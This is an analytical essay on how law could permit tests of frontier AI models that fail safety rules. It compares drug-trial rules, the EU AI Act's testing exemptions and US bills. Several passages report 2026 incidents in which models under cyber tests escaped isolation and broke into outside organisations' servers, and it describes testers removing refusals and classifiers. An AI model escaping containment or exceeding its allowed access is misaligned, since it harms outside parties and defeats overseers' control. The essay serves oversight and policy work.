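# Licensing the Testing of AI Systems That Do Not Yet Meet Safety Rules

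## Why a system that fails the rules may still need testing

A test permit is official permission to operate an AI system that fails at least one safety requirement for release. It covers a specified test, sets conditions and expires after a limited time. Regulators in older fields have long issued similar permits, allowing drug companies to give unapproved medicines to volunteers and aircraft makers to fly uncertified prototypes. The idea is newer for AI and mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Legislators have begun to draft rules that would apply to these models before anyone outside the developer uses them, and such a rule can block the tests that would show how to comply with it.

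### The circular problem

These rules are forms of licensing. Anyone who wants to carry on a high-risk activity must first get the government's permission, then report to it and follow its safety rules, as airlines, power stations and banks do. The most relevant form here is approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying it to frontier models, defines it as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. An approval covers one product and depends on test results, while a licence can cover a company or an activity.

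The rule that new drugs must be tested for safety goes back to a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Co. shipped 633 crates of a new liquid form of a strep-throat drug after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed an act in 1938 requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

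When approval depends on experiments, someone must be able to run them lawfully, and whether anyone can depends on which activity the rule bans. If the rule bans only *selling* or *releasing* a system that has not shown compliance, the developer can keep testing it in the laboratory for as long as necessary. If the rule bans *operating* the system, or *deploying* it even internally, the developer cannot lawfully run the tests it needs to get permission. Repairing the system doesn't help, because the repaired version has not shown compliance either and falls under the same ban.

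*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, argues for government control of frontier models. But it also warns that regulation could burden research on AI reliability and safety, and so worsen the problems it was supposed to solve.

Other industries have avoided this problem by separating permission to test from permission to sell. To certify a new airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the manufacturer agree on a series of tests and carry them out on prototypes, first on the ground and then in the air. Three other precedents come closer to what a frontier model would need. A drug company in the United States may give an unapproved drug to trial participants under a plan filed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A vehicle maker may ask for an exemption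 from a specific safety standard to put a limited number of vehicles that fail it on the road. And in a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises trials of new products, sometimes under relaxed rules.

### What a developer learns by running a failing system

Suppose a developer has trained a model that writes software, and the law requires every released model to refuse requests for help in breaking into other people's computers. In early checks the model helps with one such request in ten, which makes it a non-compliant system. The developer could shut it down and build a better one.

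One reason to keep the model running is to measure its full capability. The one-in-ten failure rate doesn't measure how serious the failures are. At the same rate, a model that finds unknown software flaws and combines them could do great damage, while one that repeats textbook attacks would be a nuisance. Whoever decides how tightly to guard the model needs to know which kind it is.

The developer also needs to find out why the model fails. If it fails one time in ten on average, nearly all of those failures may come late in long conversations, or when the user presents the attack as a training exercise for defenders. Testers find such patterns by running the model on many variants of the same request and comparing the results.

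Testers also have to check the repair. After the model is retrained, they have to give it the old requests again, along with new ones and harmless security questions, since a model that refuses everything would pass the rule but be useless to people who defend networks. In each of these tests, they are running a system that has not yet been shown to comply.

A developer can sometimes learn all this from a smaller or older model that does comply, since a fault in the training data may well show up in a small model too. But such a model is a poor guide to the capabilities of the system that fails the rules. Anderljung and colleagues say that a defining problem of frontier models is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. *Certified Safe* also describes sudden jumps in ability, though it notes a dispute about whether the jumps are real or result from how researchers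 measure ability. The dispute matters less to a regulator than it seems to, because testers who measure at intervals with imperfect tests will be surprised in either case.

### Why testers switch protections off

Tests for dangerous capabilities often run the model with reduced safeguards, which means that testers switch off or weaken protections that a released model would have. OpenAI (2026) described an example in July 2026, a benchmark called ExploitGym that prompts models to pursue advanced attacks on software by complex routes. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests and left out the production classifiers, separate programs that stop a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity in the released product. OpenAI said its aim was to estimate the models' maximal capability.

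A hypothetical model that can solve 60 of 100 attack tasks, but refuses half of all tasks more or less at random, would score about 30. A regulator who took that score as a measure of ability would think the model half as capable as it is, and so underestimate the danger.

The unprotected score is a better estimate than the protected score of what a determined attacker would get, because safeguards can be bypassed or removed. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that new ways of getting round safeguards appeared every month, many of them in the open academic literature. Theft is worse, because a thief who copies the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, can run it without any of the developer's separate classifiers. If the protections held, only the protected score would matter, since users would only ever meet the protected model. The gap between the two scores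 shows how much difference the safeguards make.

A model that would comply with the rules on release does not comply during a capability test, because the testers have removed the features that made it comply. If the law requires those features whenever the model runs, the test breaks the law even for the safest model on the market.

Testers must leave a product's safeguards on to check whether it refuses what it should. The case for removing protections covers only those that would lower the score, and does not justify relaxing the isolation or monitoring of the computers. In OpenAI's test, the models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards listed protections during evaluation and monitoring of internal tests among the things to strengthen.

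### Four situations

How much harm a non-compliant system can do depends heavily on where it runs and for what purpose, so four situations need separate names. A *contained test* is meant to have no effect outside the tester's own isolated computers. *Internal use* means using an unreleased model for the developer's own work, other than testing the model. An *outside trial* is a test that exposes people or systems outside the developer to the model. *Release* means making the model available to customers or the public as a product.

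The software-writing model from the earlier example could pass through all four in half a year. In March, testers give it 200 break-in tasks on a sealed group of machines, with its refusals switched off. In April, the company's engineers start using it to write their own code, which goes into working products, and nobody is measuring anything. In June, a dozen banks try a repaired version on their networks for six weeks and report the results. In September, any paying customer can use it. The model is the same throughout apart from the repair, but the people and machines it can affect change at every step.

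Models do not always move through the four in order, and one model can be in two of them at about the same time. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The company described this as a testing period before wider availability, which is close to an outside trial. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the cyber test that OpenAI disclosed the following month. A permit therefore has to name the use, because naming only the model would leave it unclear which of these activities the permit covered.

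The border between testing and internal use is likely to cause the most trouble. *Certified Safe* lists five challenges to putting approval regulation into practice. The first is unsanctioned deployment, and its example is internal deployment. Some models are only ever used internally. OpenAI later explained that the more capable model in its cyber test was a research prototype for internal use that it had never intended to release. A safety rule that took effect only at release would never have applied to that model.

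### Licensing proposals since 2023

Some proposals sought to close that gap by licensing development as well as release, and Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for this in the early debate. They considered a licence for wide deployment, which a developer would obtain and keep by showing compliance with safety standards. They added that this might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, and that a licence for development could complement it. Someone could steal or leak a model before deployment. Developers also use models internally and test them on a small scale with paid online workers well before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

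A development licence might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions, and the US register of people who hold certain highly dangerous germs and toxins. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the systems of 2023 could have created burdens out of proportion to the risk.

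Neither licence settles what a developer may do with a finished model that has failed a requirement. A deployment licence comes after the tests, and a development licence, as sketched, covers how a developer trains and guards a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) partly answers the question. Under its scheme, a developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a large threshold of computation. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments, and only a model that met every requirement could go into use. Testing a model that has not yet shown compliance would therefore be a normal stage of the process. A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would begin with only a duty to notify the government of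 planned training runs, and might later require official approval for particular runs.

American law has so far imposed lighter requirements. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary, classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers give the government access to the models being assessed for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners.

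In practice, the arrangement has been stricter than "voluntary" suggests. In the same month, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, O'Brien reported, the administration let it supply one of them to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By July the White House was deciding which organisations got early access to new models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,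 called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Bills now before Congress, none of which is law, would put parts of this into statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released. It also describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft under which government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all.

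As of early December 2026, the United States has no statute or published federal rule that provides a test permit for frontier models. No other country is known to issue one, but this finding is weaker because it rests on an absence of reports, not on a review of each country's law. No published federal rule in the United States requires a developer to ask permission before it runs a contained test with reduced safeguards. The two bills that would regulate internal deployment could change that. The drafters of such a law have to decide whether a developer's own test counts as deployment and, if it does, provide a lawful way to run it.

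## Deciding which tests need permission

A law can leave a developer's own tests unregulated, require notice of them, require a permit, or forbid them. A drafter will probably need more than one of these options, because tests range from asking a model the same 500 harmless questions after every update to telling a model without safeguards to attack software.

### Four ways to treat a test

The main argument against requiring permission for tests is that there are so many of them. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 tests a year and an official needs ten hours to review each plan. The reviews would take 20,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about eleven people on one company, and nearly all of the plans would be harmless. The burden would be greatest for university researchers, who have no compliance staff.

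The drawback of excluding tests is that the regulator hears of a dangerous one only if the tester chooses to report it or something goes wrong. An exclusion also gives companies a reason to describe other activities as tests. A company whose model cannot pass the release rules could keep it "in testing" for a year while its engineers use it every day. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct that "walks the line between legal avoidance and evasion", and one tier of their taxonomy covers firms that rely on exemptions in the European Union's AI law.

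Under a notice rule, the developer files a short description of the test and may then start. The regulator learns who is testing what, and can inspect a sample of tests or compare the notices with later incidents. Notice takes little work, but it doesn't stop a reckless plan unless the regulator also has the power to object. If the law adds that power and a waiting period, notice becomes close to a permit, except that the developer may go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond.

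A permit requirement lets a reviewer read the protocol, the written plan of the test, before anyone runs it, and insist on better isolation or a smaller test. Requiring a permit is worthwhile when a test could harm people who had no say in it, or cause harm that nobody could undo. But permits delay testing, and reviewers will sometimes wrongly refuse a test that would have found a fault. Some developers would also test less.

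Forbidding a test makes sense if an escape would be so bad that no result could justify the risk, or if a safer method would give the same answer. Such a ban must also cover use of the model. Otherwise a company could use the model but could not lawfully test it for faults.

Much of the pressure on legislators is for more testing. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models before deployment "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Such a law would also need to provide a legal way to do the testing.

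### Where the line could fall

A rule could apply only to models above a certain level of capability. That targets the right models, but a developer may not know a new model's level until it has run the test. The rule could therefore presume that a new model is highly capable if the developer trained it with more computation than the last model it assessed, until tests show otherwise.

Reduced safeguards are an easier trigger to apply, because testers know beforehand which protections they will switch off. On its own, this trigger covers too many tests, since a weak model without safeguards poses little danger. It also discourages accurate testing, because if switching off refusals brings three months of review, some developers will leave them on and report a score that understates what the model can do.

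An inspector can check network access, but the plan for a test may show no route to the internet when one exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and a model at Anthropic also left its test environment and got into three outside organisations. A rule based only on planned network access could miss such a test.

Whether a test exposes outsiders is the criterion most closely tied to harm. A bank that tries out a model on its own network can agree terms in advance, but a company can't do so when an escaped model attacks its servers. Planned exposure is easy to identify and is a good reason to require a permit. Unplanned exposure is discovered only afterwards, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to apply for a permit, though it can still determine who pays for the damage.

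These criteria work better together. A law might exempt ordinary tests, require notice when testers reduce the safeguards on a model presumed to be capable, and require a permit when such a test has any route to outside systems or deliberately exposes outsiders. If 40 of the 2,000 runs met the permit conditions, reviewing them would take 400 hours, less than a quarter of one person's working year.

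It is harder to say whether a sealed test of a highly capable model should also need a permit. The 2026 escapes suggest that it should, at least until the developer has shown that the isolation works, because the models that escaped also started out in supposedly contained environments.

### The EU's exclusions for testing and research

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act generally exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to exempt activities.

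*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify conformity. The Act sets procedures for such tests but does not define real-world conditions in general terms, which leaves doubt about borderline cases, such as a system in "silent mode" that runs in a real workplace without anyone acting on its output.

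Article 2(6) separately excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion applies to the system or model itself, even after people start using it, whereas Article 2(8) excludes an activity up to a certain moment.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) narrowly, taking the words "specifically" and "sole" to exclude a model that also serves other purposes. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory introduction, separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither.

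To fill the gap, Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, scientific research on AI would include experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they want to study. It would not include work on training methods that patch weaknesses in a company's current systems.

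The analogy is only a starting point. Pistillo points out that some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, and that the EU's data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission may choose a wider reading. Purpose is also a hard criterion to apply, since a general finding about how models learn may end up in the next product.

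Article 2(6) is therefore a poor fit for a company testing a model it hopes to sell, and the company has to rely on Article 2(8). Academics can't assume they are protected either. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act.

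### Whether the Act covers internal use

Pistillo argues that the exclusion for testing ends when a system is first deployed, even if only inside the company, because the definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A developer that gives engineers in Dublin a coding system for their daily work has supplied it for its own use, so the Act applies from that day.

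The Act also applies to organisations in the Union that use an AI system under their own authority, which could include the developer. It covers foreign developers too when people in the Union use their system's output. An American company that runs a research system only in California might still come under the Act if it sends the results to its European staff.

If testers attack the software-writing model in March and engineers start using it in April, then on Pistillo's reading the Act covers the April use but not the March tests. The wording of Article 2(8) also creates a problem for retesting. If testers switch off the model's refusals again in May, that test no longer comes before first use, so the developer loses the exclusion unless the repaired version counts as a new model.

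The main counterargument is that the Act, read literally, does not cover a frontier model used only internally. The Act applies to AI *systems* when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, but to general-purpose *models*, which include frontier models, only when a provider places them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

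Pistillo replies that a bare model is of little use to a company, so the company builds it into a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a provider that puts its own model into service this way should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Otherwise the Act would cover weaker systems in internal use and miss the most capable ones. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since their examples of market placement include a general-purpose model used for internal processes.

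This is a reasonable reading, but it relies heavily on a recital. Recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override one, as Pistillo says when discussing a different recital. Recital 97 also contains an exception that supports the opposite reading. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Some internal research might qualify, but writing code that goes into products, as the engineers do in April, would be harder to fit within the exception.

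A company might also avoid the Act altogether by keeping an internal model away from its European staff and sending none of its output to Europe. Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question, and the Commission has not settled it. In September 2026, the Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" count as placing it on the market.

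### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been dealing with the two companies since the summer escapes. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with both. On 2 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers. MLex reported that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide.

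Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes became public in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents that the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers.

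Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A breach of the Act can cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Commission has not announced a finding against either company.

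Lawyers and officials disagree about whether Article 2(8) protects a test that harms outsiders (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; interviews relayed in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, similarly concludes that the OpenAI escape probably falls outside the Act's reporting regime, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before market placement.

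An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face, a company with customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

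Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither a supply nor an intended use. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either, since it describes planned tests with participants and prior approval.

But instead of treating the escape as a launch, the Commission could argue that the company had already placed the model on the market through internal use. It could also look at what the company did before the test. Stanciuc reports, again from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. For models that the Act covers, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies during development, before they are placed on the market. This second argument would work better against a model that the company later sells in Europe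 than against a research prototype that it never releases.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption was that broad. He has a point, because a developer cannot plan to comply if it learns whether its test was exempt only after the test has gone wrong. A clearer clause would make the exclusion depend on things the tester controls beforehand, such as isolation and monitoring. A separate clause could cover liability for harm to outsiders, whether or not the test was exempt.

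### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this with the EU Act, which has no such wording. The California duty does not depend on a release date, so it can cover a model that the company never intends to sell.

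SB 53, however, does not make developers wait for approval. A company may test a model with its refusals switched off, and then use it internally, without asking an official. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

AEI found that the New York and Illinois laws share their main parts with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, across state and international rules, on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Before release, then, the three states rely on disclosure and the developer's own procedures rather than licensing individual tests. A drafter who borrows this model would do well to copy California's explicit reference to internal use, because otherwise a company could write a framework that covers only products.

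### Bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI now before Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would go further. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's duty on internal use could stay in force. But the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from which FRONTIER grew, included a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

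FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July with four co-sponsors, and Trahan has since revised it. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR requires approval for release, so that requirement alone does not cover a developer's contained tests or internal use.

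Both bills rely on independent verification organisations to examine models. To avoid the circular problem, the final text needs to specify that handing a model to a verifier does not count as releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act most directly raises the question of whether developers need permission to run their own tests, because government evaluators stationed inside the companies would test models before internal deployment too. If "internal deployment" includes running a model to test it, the developer would have to wait for the evaluators before running its own tests. The evaluators could still test the model, but a developer trying to fix a fault might have to wait for them to test each new version.

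Hashim and colleagues mention no exception for a developer's own tests in any of the three bills, and a drafter should not count on courts to supply one. A short definition would be enough, for example one stating that deployment does not include running a model under a written protocol, on isolated computers, when nobody uses the output for other work. The last condition keeps the exception from covering the engineers who use the software-writing model in April.

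SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability could apply to an escaped test without requiring a permit office to approve anything first. It encourages care, but it compensates for damage after it happens and is worth little if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, restrict how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders to halt would be available almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

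Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to forbidding tests. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The permit Wilkins described, for any work on "advanced" AI, could also cover testing, but the drafters would still have to say whether it allows a developer to run a model that has failed a requirement. A permanent ban raises a further difficulty because a developer may need to test a system to find out whether the ban applies to it.

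The table shows who may test and use models under these laws and bills. None of the bills is in force.

| Law or bill | Developer's own contained test | Internal use | Outside trial or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any developer may test before market placement or first use; Article 2(8) excludes the activity | Disputed: Pistillo argues that the Act applies, and the Commission told MLex that it might | Real-world tests fall outside the exclusion; the Act's duties apply on market placement |
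| California, SB 53 | Developers need no test permit | Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk | Transparency, safety framework and incident reporting; no prior approval |
| New York and Illinois laws | Developers need no test permit | Depends on how far the framework and reporting duties extend inside the company | Transparency, safety framework and incident reporting; no prior approval |
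| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No testing exception in Hashim and colleagues' account | No separate approval in the same account | Independent verifiers examine models; the government may block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval requirement attaches to release | Approval requirement attaches to release | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Depends on whether a test counts as internal deployment | Government evaluators test the model first | Government evaluators test the model first; it must meet federal standards |
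| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Work on "advanced" AI needs a permit; superintelligence is illegal | The same permit and ban | The same permit and ban |

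## Permission by filed plan: how drug and device trials are allowed

American drug law combines a notice rule with a permit rule. A company files its plan for a trial with the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency stops it. A similar rule applies to medical device trials, except that an ethics board can clear the less risky studies without the FDA. For someone drafting a test permit, these rules on trials are more useful than the rules on approving finished drugs, which people who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind.

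### From a ban on shipping to a lawful trial

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. Without an exception, a company could not send the drug to the hospitals whose results it needed for the application, and drug makers would face the same circular problem as AI developers.

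Part 312 of the federal drug rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), allows trials of unapproved drugs through an exemption. Once its application is in effect, a company may lawfully ship the drug to the doctors testing it, but may not market it. A law on frontier models could likewise keep its ban on release and exempt runs of the model under a filed protocol.

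A company needs the exemption only for experiments on people. Part 312 doesn't apply to a drug intended solely for test tubes or laboratory animals if the company follows a separate shipping rule. It also doesn't apply to some studies of drugs already on sale, provided that, among other things, they don't significantly raise the risk. By analogy, a developer could test a released model without filing anything if its safeguards were on, and a contained test would count as laboratory work.

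The second half of that analogy is weak, because a drug doesn't leave the test tube by itself. After the escapes of 2026, a laboratory exemption for AI would have to require proof that the system is isolated.

### What the sponsor files

The sponsor is the company, university or person that initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor's application describes the studies planned for the coming year and estimates how many patients will receive the drug. It also covers how the drug is made, the results of animal studies, any earlier use in humans, and any withdrawals in other countries for safety reasons. It must name the people who judged from the laboratory results that the trial was reasonably safe, and give their qualifications.

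Each study needs a protocol, which states the purpose, who will run the study and where, who may take part, the maximum dose, how long each person will take the drug and how doctors will watch for harm. Most of this carries over to a frontier model. The drug's composition corresponds to the exact version of the model and the software around it, and the maximum dose corresponds to a cap on the model's permissions and running time. Naming the people who judged the test safe would take a developer almost no effort.

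Toxicology is much harder to carry over to AI. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage and statistical methods for estimating its probability. Nobody has a comparable way to convert a model's score of 60 out of 100 on attack tasks into the probability that it will damage a bank's network.

The rules allow the protocol for a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in humans, to be brief and flexible, with full detail only where safety depends on it. But Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA's biologics centre, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that existing guidance was not specific to Phase 1, and that sponsors routinely sent too much data because they feared the FDA would put their trials on hold. An AI permit office could avoid some of this excess by publishing the minimum contents of an application for a small first test.

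In September, the FDA (2026) announced a pilot programme in which outside research institutions, such as academic medical centres, advise sponsors on their first filing for a human trial. Sponsors in the pilot can submit an application in parts, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*. A similar service could help university researchers who want to test a frontier model.

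### The 30-day rule

The 30 days start when the FDA receives the application. The agency can clear the trial sooner or stop it with a clinical hold. If it does neither, the application takes effect after 30 days without a letter of approval. For an application to *sell* a drug, the agency has 180 days to approve it or offer the company a hearing, and the company still can't sell the drug if the agency doesn't respond in that time.

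The rule protects sponsors from a slow office, but it works only if the office has enough staff. The FDA's drug centre receives about 1,500 new trial applications a year and has long experience of reading them. If a new AI office could read 30 plans a month and developers filed 50, 20 tests a month would start under plans that no one in government had read.

Some trials cannot start just because the FDA has not objected within 30 days. For emergency research on patients who cannot consent, the sponsor must file a separate application and wait for written authorisation. A trial of a device that the FDA has banned also needs an express order. An AI law could likewise let most tests start after 30 days if the regulator does not object, but require written approval for the most dangerous ones.

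A month is a long wait for a developer that retrains its model every week. Drug law partly avoids this problem because the wait applies only to the first application. Once that application is in effect, the sponsor can start another study as soon as it has sent the protocol to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it. The sponsor must take the same two steps before raising the dose or significantly increasing the number of subjects. If a change removes an immediate hazard, the sponsor can make it first and file the paperwork afterwards.

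An AI developer could likewise use one filing for a series of versions, and amend it whenever a change raised the risk, for example by giving the model internet access. The drawback is that amendments could turn a cautious first plan into a very different one without another waiting period. The FDA acknowledged in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that studies could change significantly "in direction or scope" once begun, and gave this as one reason it needed a fast way to stop them.

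### Ethics boards

Even when the FDA does not respond to a filed plan, a trial needs express approval from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on human subjects. The sponsor must commit to having a board approve each study and keep it under review. The doctors running the trial must also obtain informed consent, which means that each participant learns the risks and agrees to take part.

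A developer could set up a similar board for model tests, but it would need a different mandate, because a medical board protects research subjects and a contained cyber test has no human subjects. A board with the usual mandate could have read OpenAI's plan and concluded that it had no one to protect, since Hugging Face was not a participant. A board for AI tests would have to consider harm to outsiders, and its members would need to know enough about computer security to judge whether the isolation was adequate.

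Mikhail lists board review, along with contracts between sponsors and hospitals, among the causes of delay after the FDA has cleared a trial. Mikhail also says Phase 1 trials may take up to two years in the United States and are completed in nine months in China. This compares an American maximum with what looks like a typical Chinese figure, so the real gap may be smaller. Either way, the FDA's 30 days can account for only a small part of the gap.

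### The three phases

Sponsors generally test a new drug on people in three phases, which may overlap. The table gives the usual number of participants in each phase, from Part 312, and a possible counterpart for the software-writing model that a dozen banks tried in June.

| Phase | Usual number of subjects | What the sponsor must learn | Possible counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
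| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises; enough to design a sound Phase 2 | Trained staff at one bank use the model on copies of its systems and add permissions one at a time |
| 2 | Usually no more than several hundred | Whether the drug works for a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects | A few banks use the model for one task and compare the results with those of staff working without it |
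| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Enough about safety and effectiveness to weigh benefit against risk and write the label | Many banks use the model under nearly normal conditions |

The sponsor doesn't need a new licence for each phase. At the end of Phase 2, it can ask to meet the FDA to consider whether Phase 3 would be safe and try to agree on its design. Unless the science changes significantly, the FDA then presumes that the objectives and design of studies that follow the agreement are good enough to support approval. An AI developer would also benefit from knowing in advance which results would count towards release.

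Capping the number of subjects limits the risk of a drug trial, because a drug given to 20 people mostly puts those 20 at risk. A similar cap would not be enough for AI, since a model tested at only 12 banks could affect millions of customers if it had access to the banks' live networks. An AI permit should therefore limit the accounts and machines the model can reach and the number of copies that run at once.

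Small trials also miss rare events. If none of 80 subjects suffers a certain side effect, its true rate could still be nearly 4%. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of subjects. By the same rule, a model that completes 500 runs without a breach could still have a breach rate of about 0.6%. This second limit assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones, and they may not if the developer has since given the model a new tool.

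### The clinical hold

A clinical hold can delay a trial that has not begun or suspend one under way. A hold can cover all or only some of the studies under an application, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* page. While a running study is on hold, the sponsor may not enrol anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

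The main ground for a hold in Phase 1 is an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the subjects. The FDA can also impose a hold if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure they rely on is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It can hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women because of a possible risk to their fertility or future children. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a study whose design is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives.

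Before imposing a hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can impose the hold by telephone but must give written reasons within 30 days. Some commenters on the drug rules wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had used up its appeals. The FDA kept the procedure fast, explaining that its reviewers have little time to decide before a study may start.

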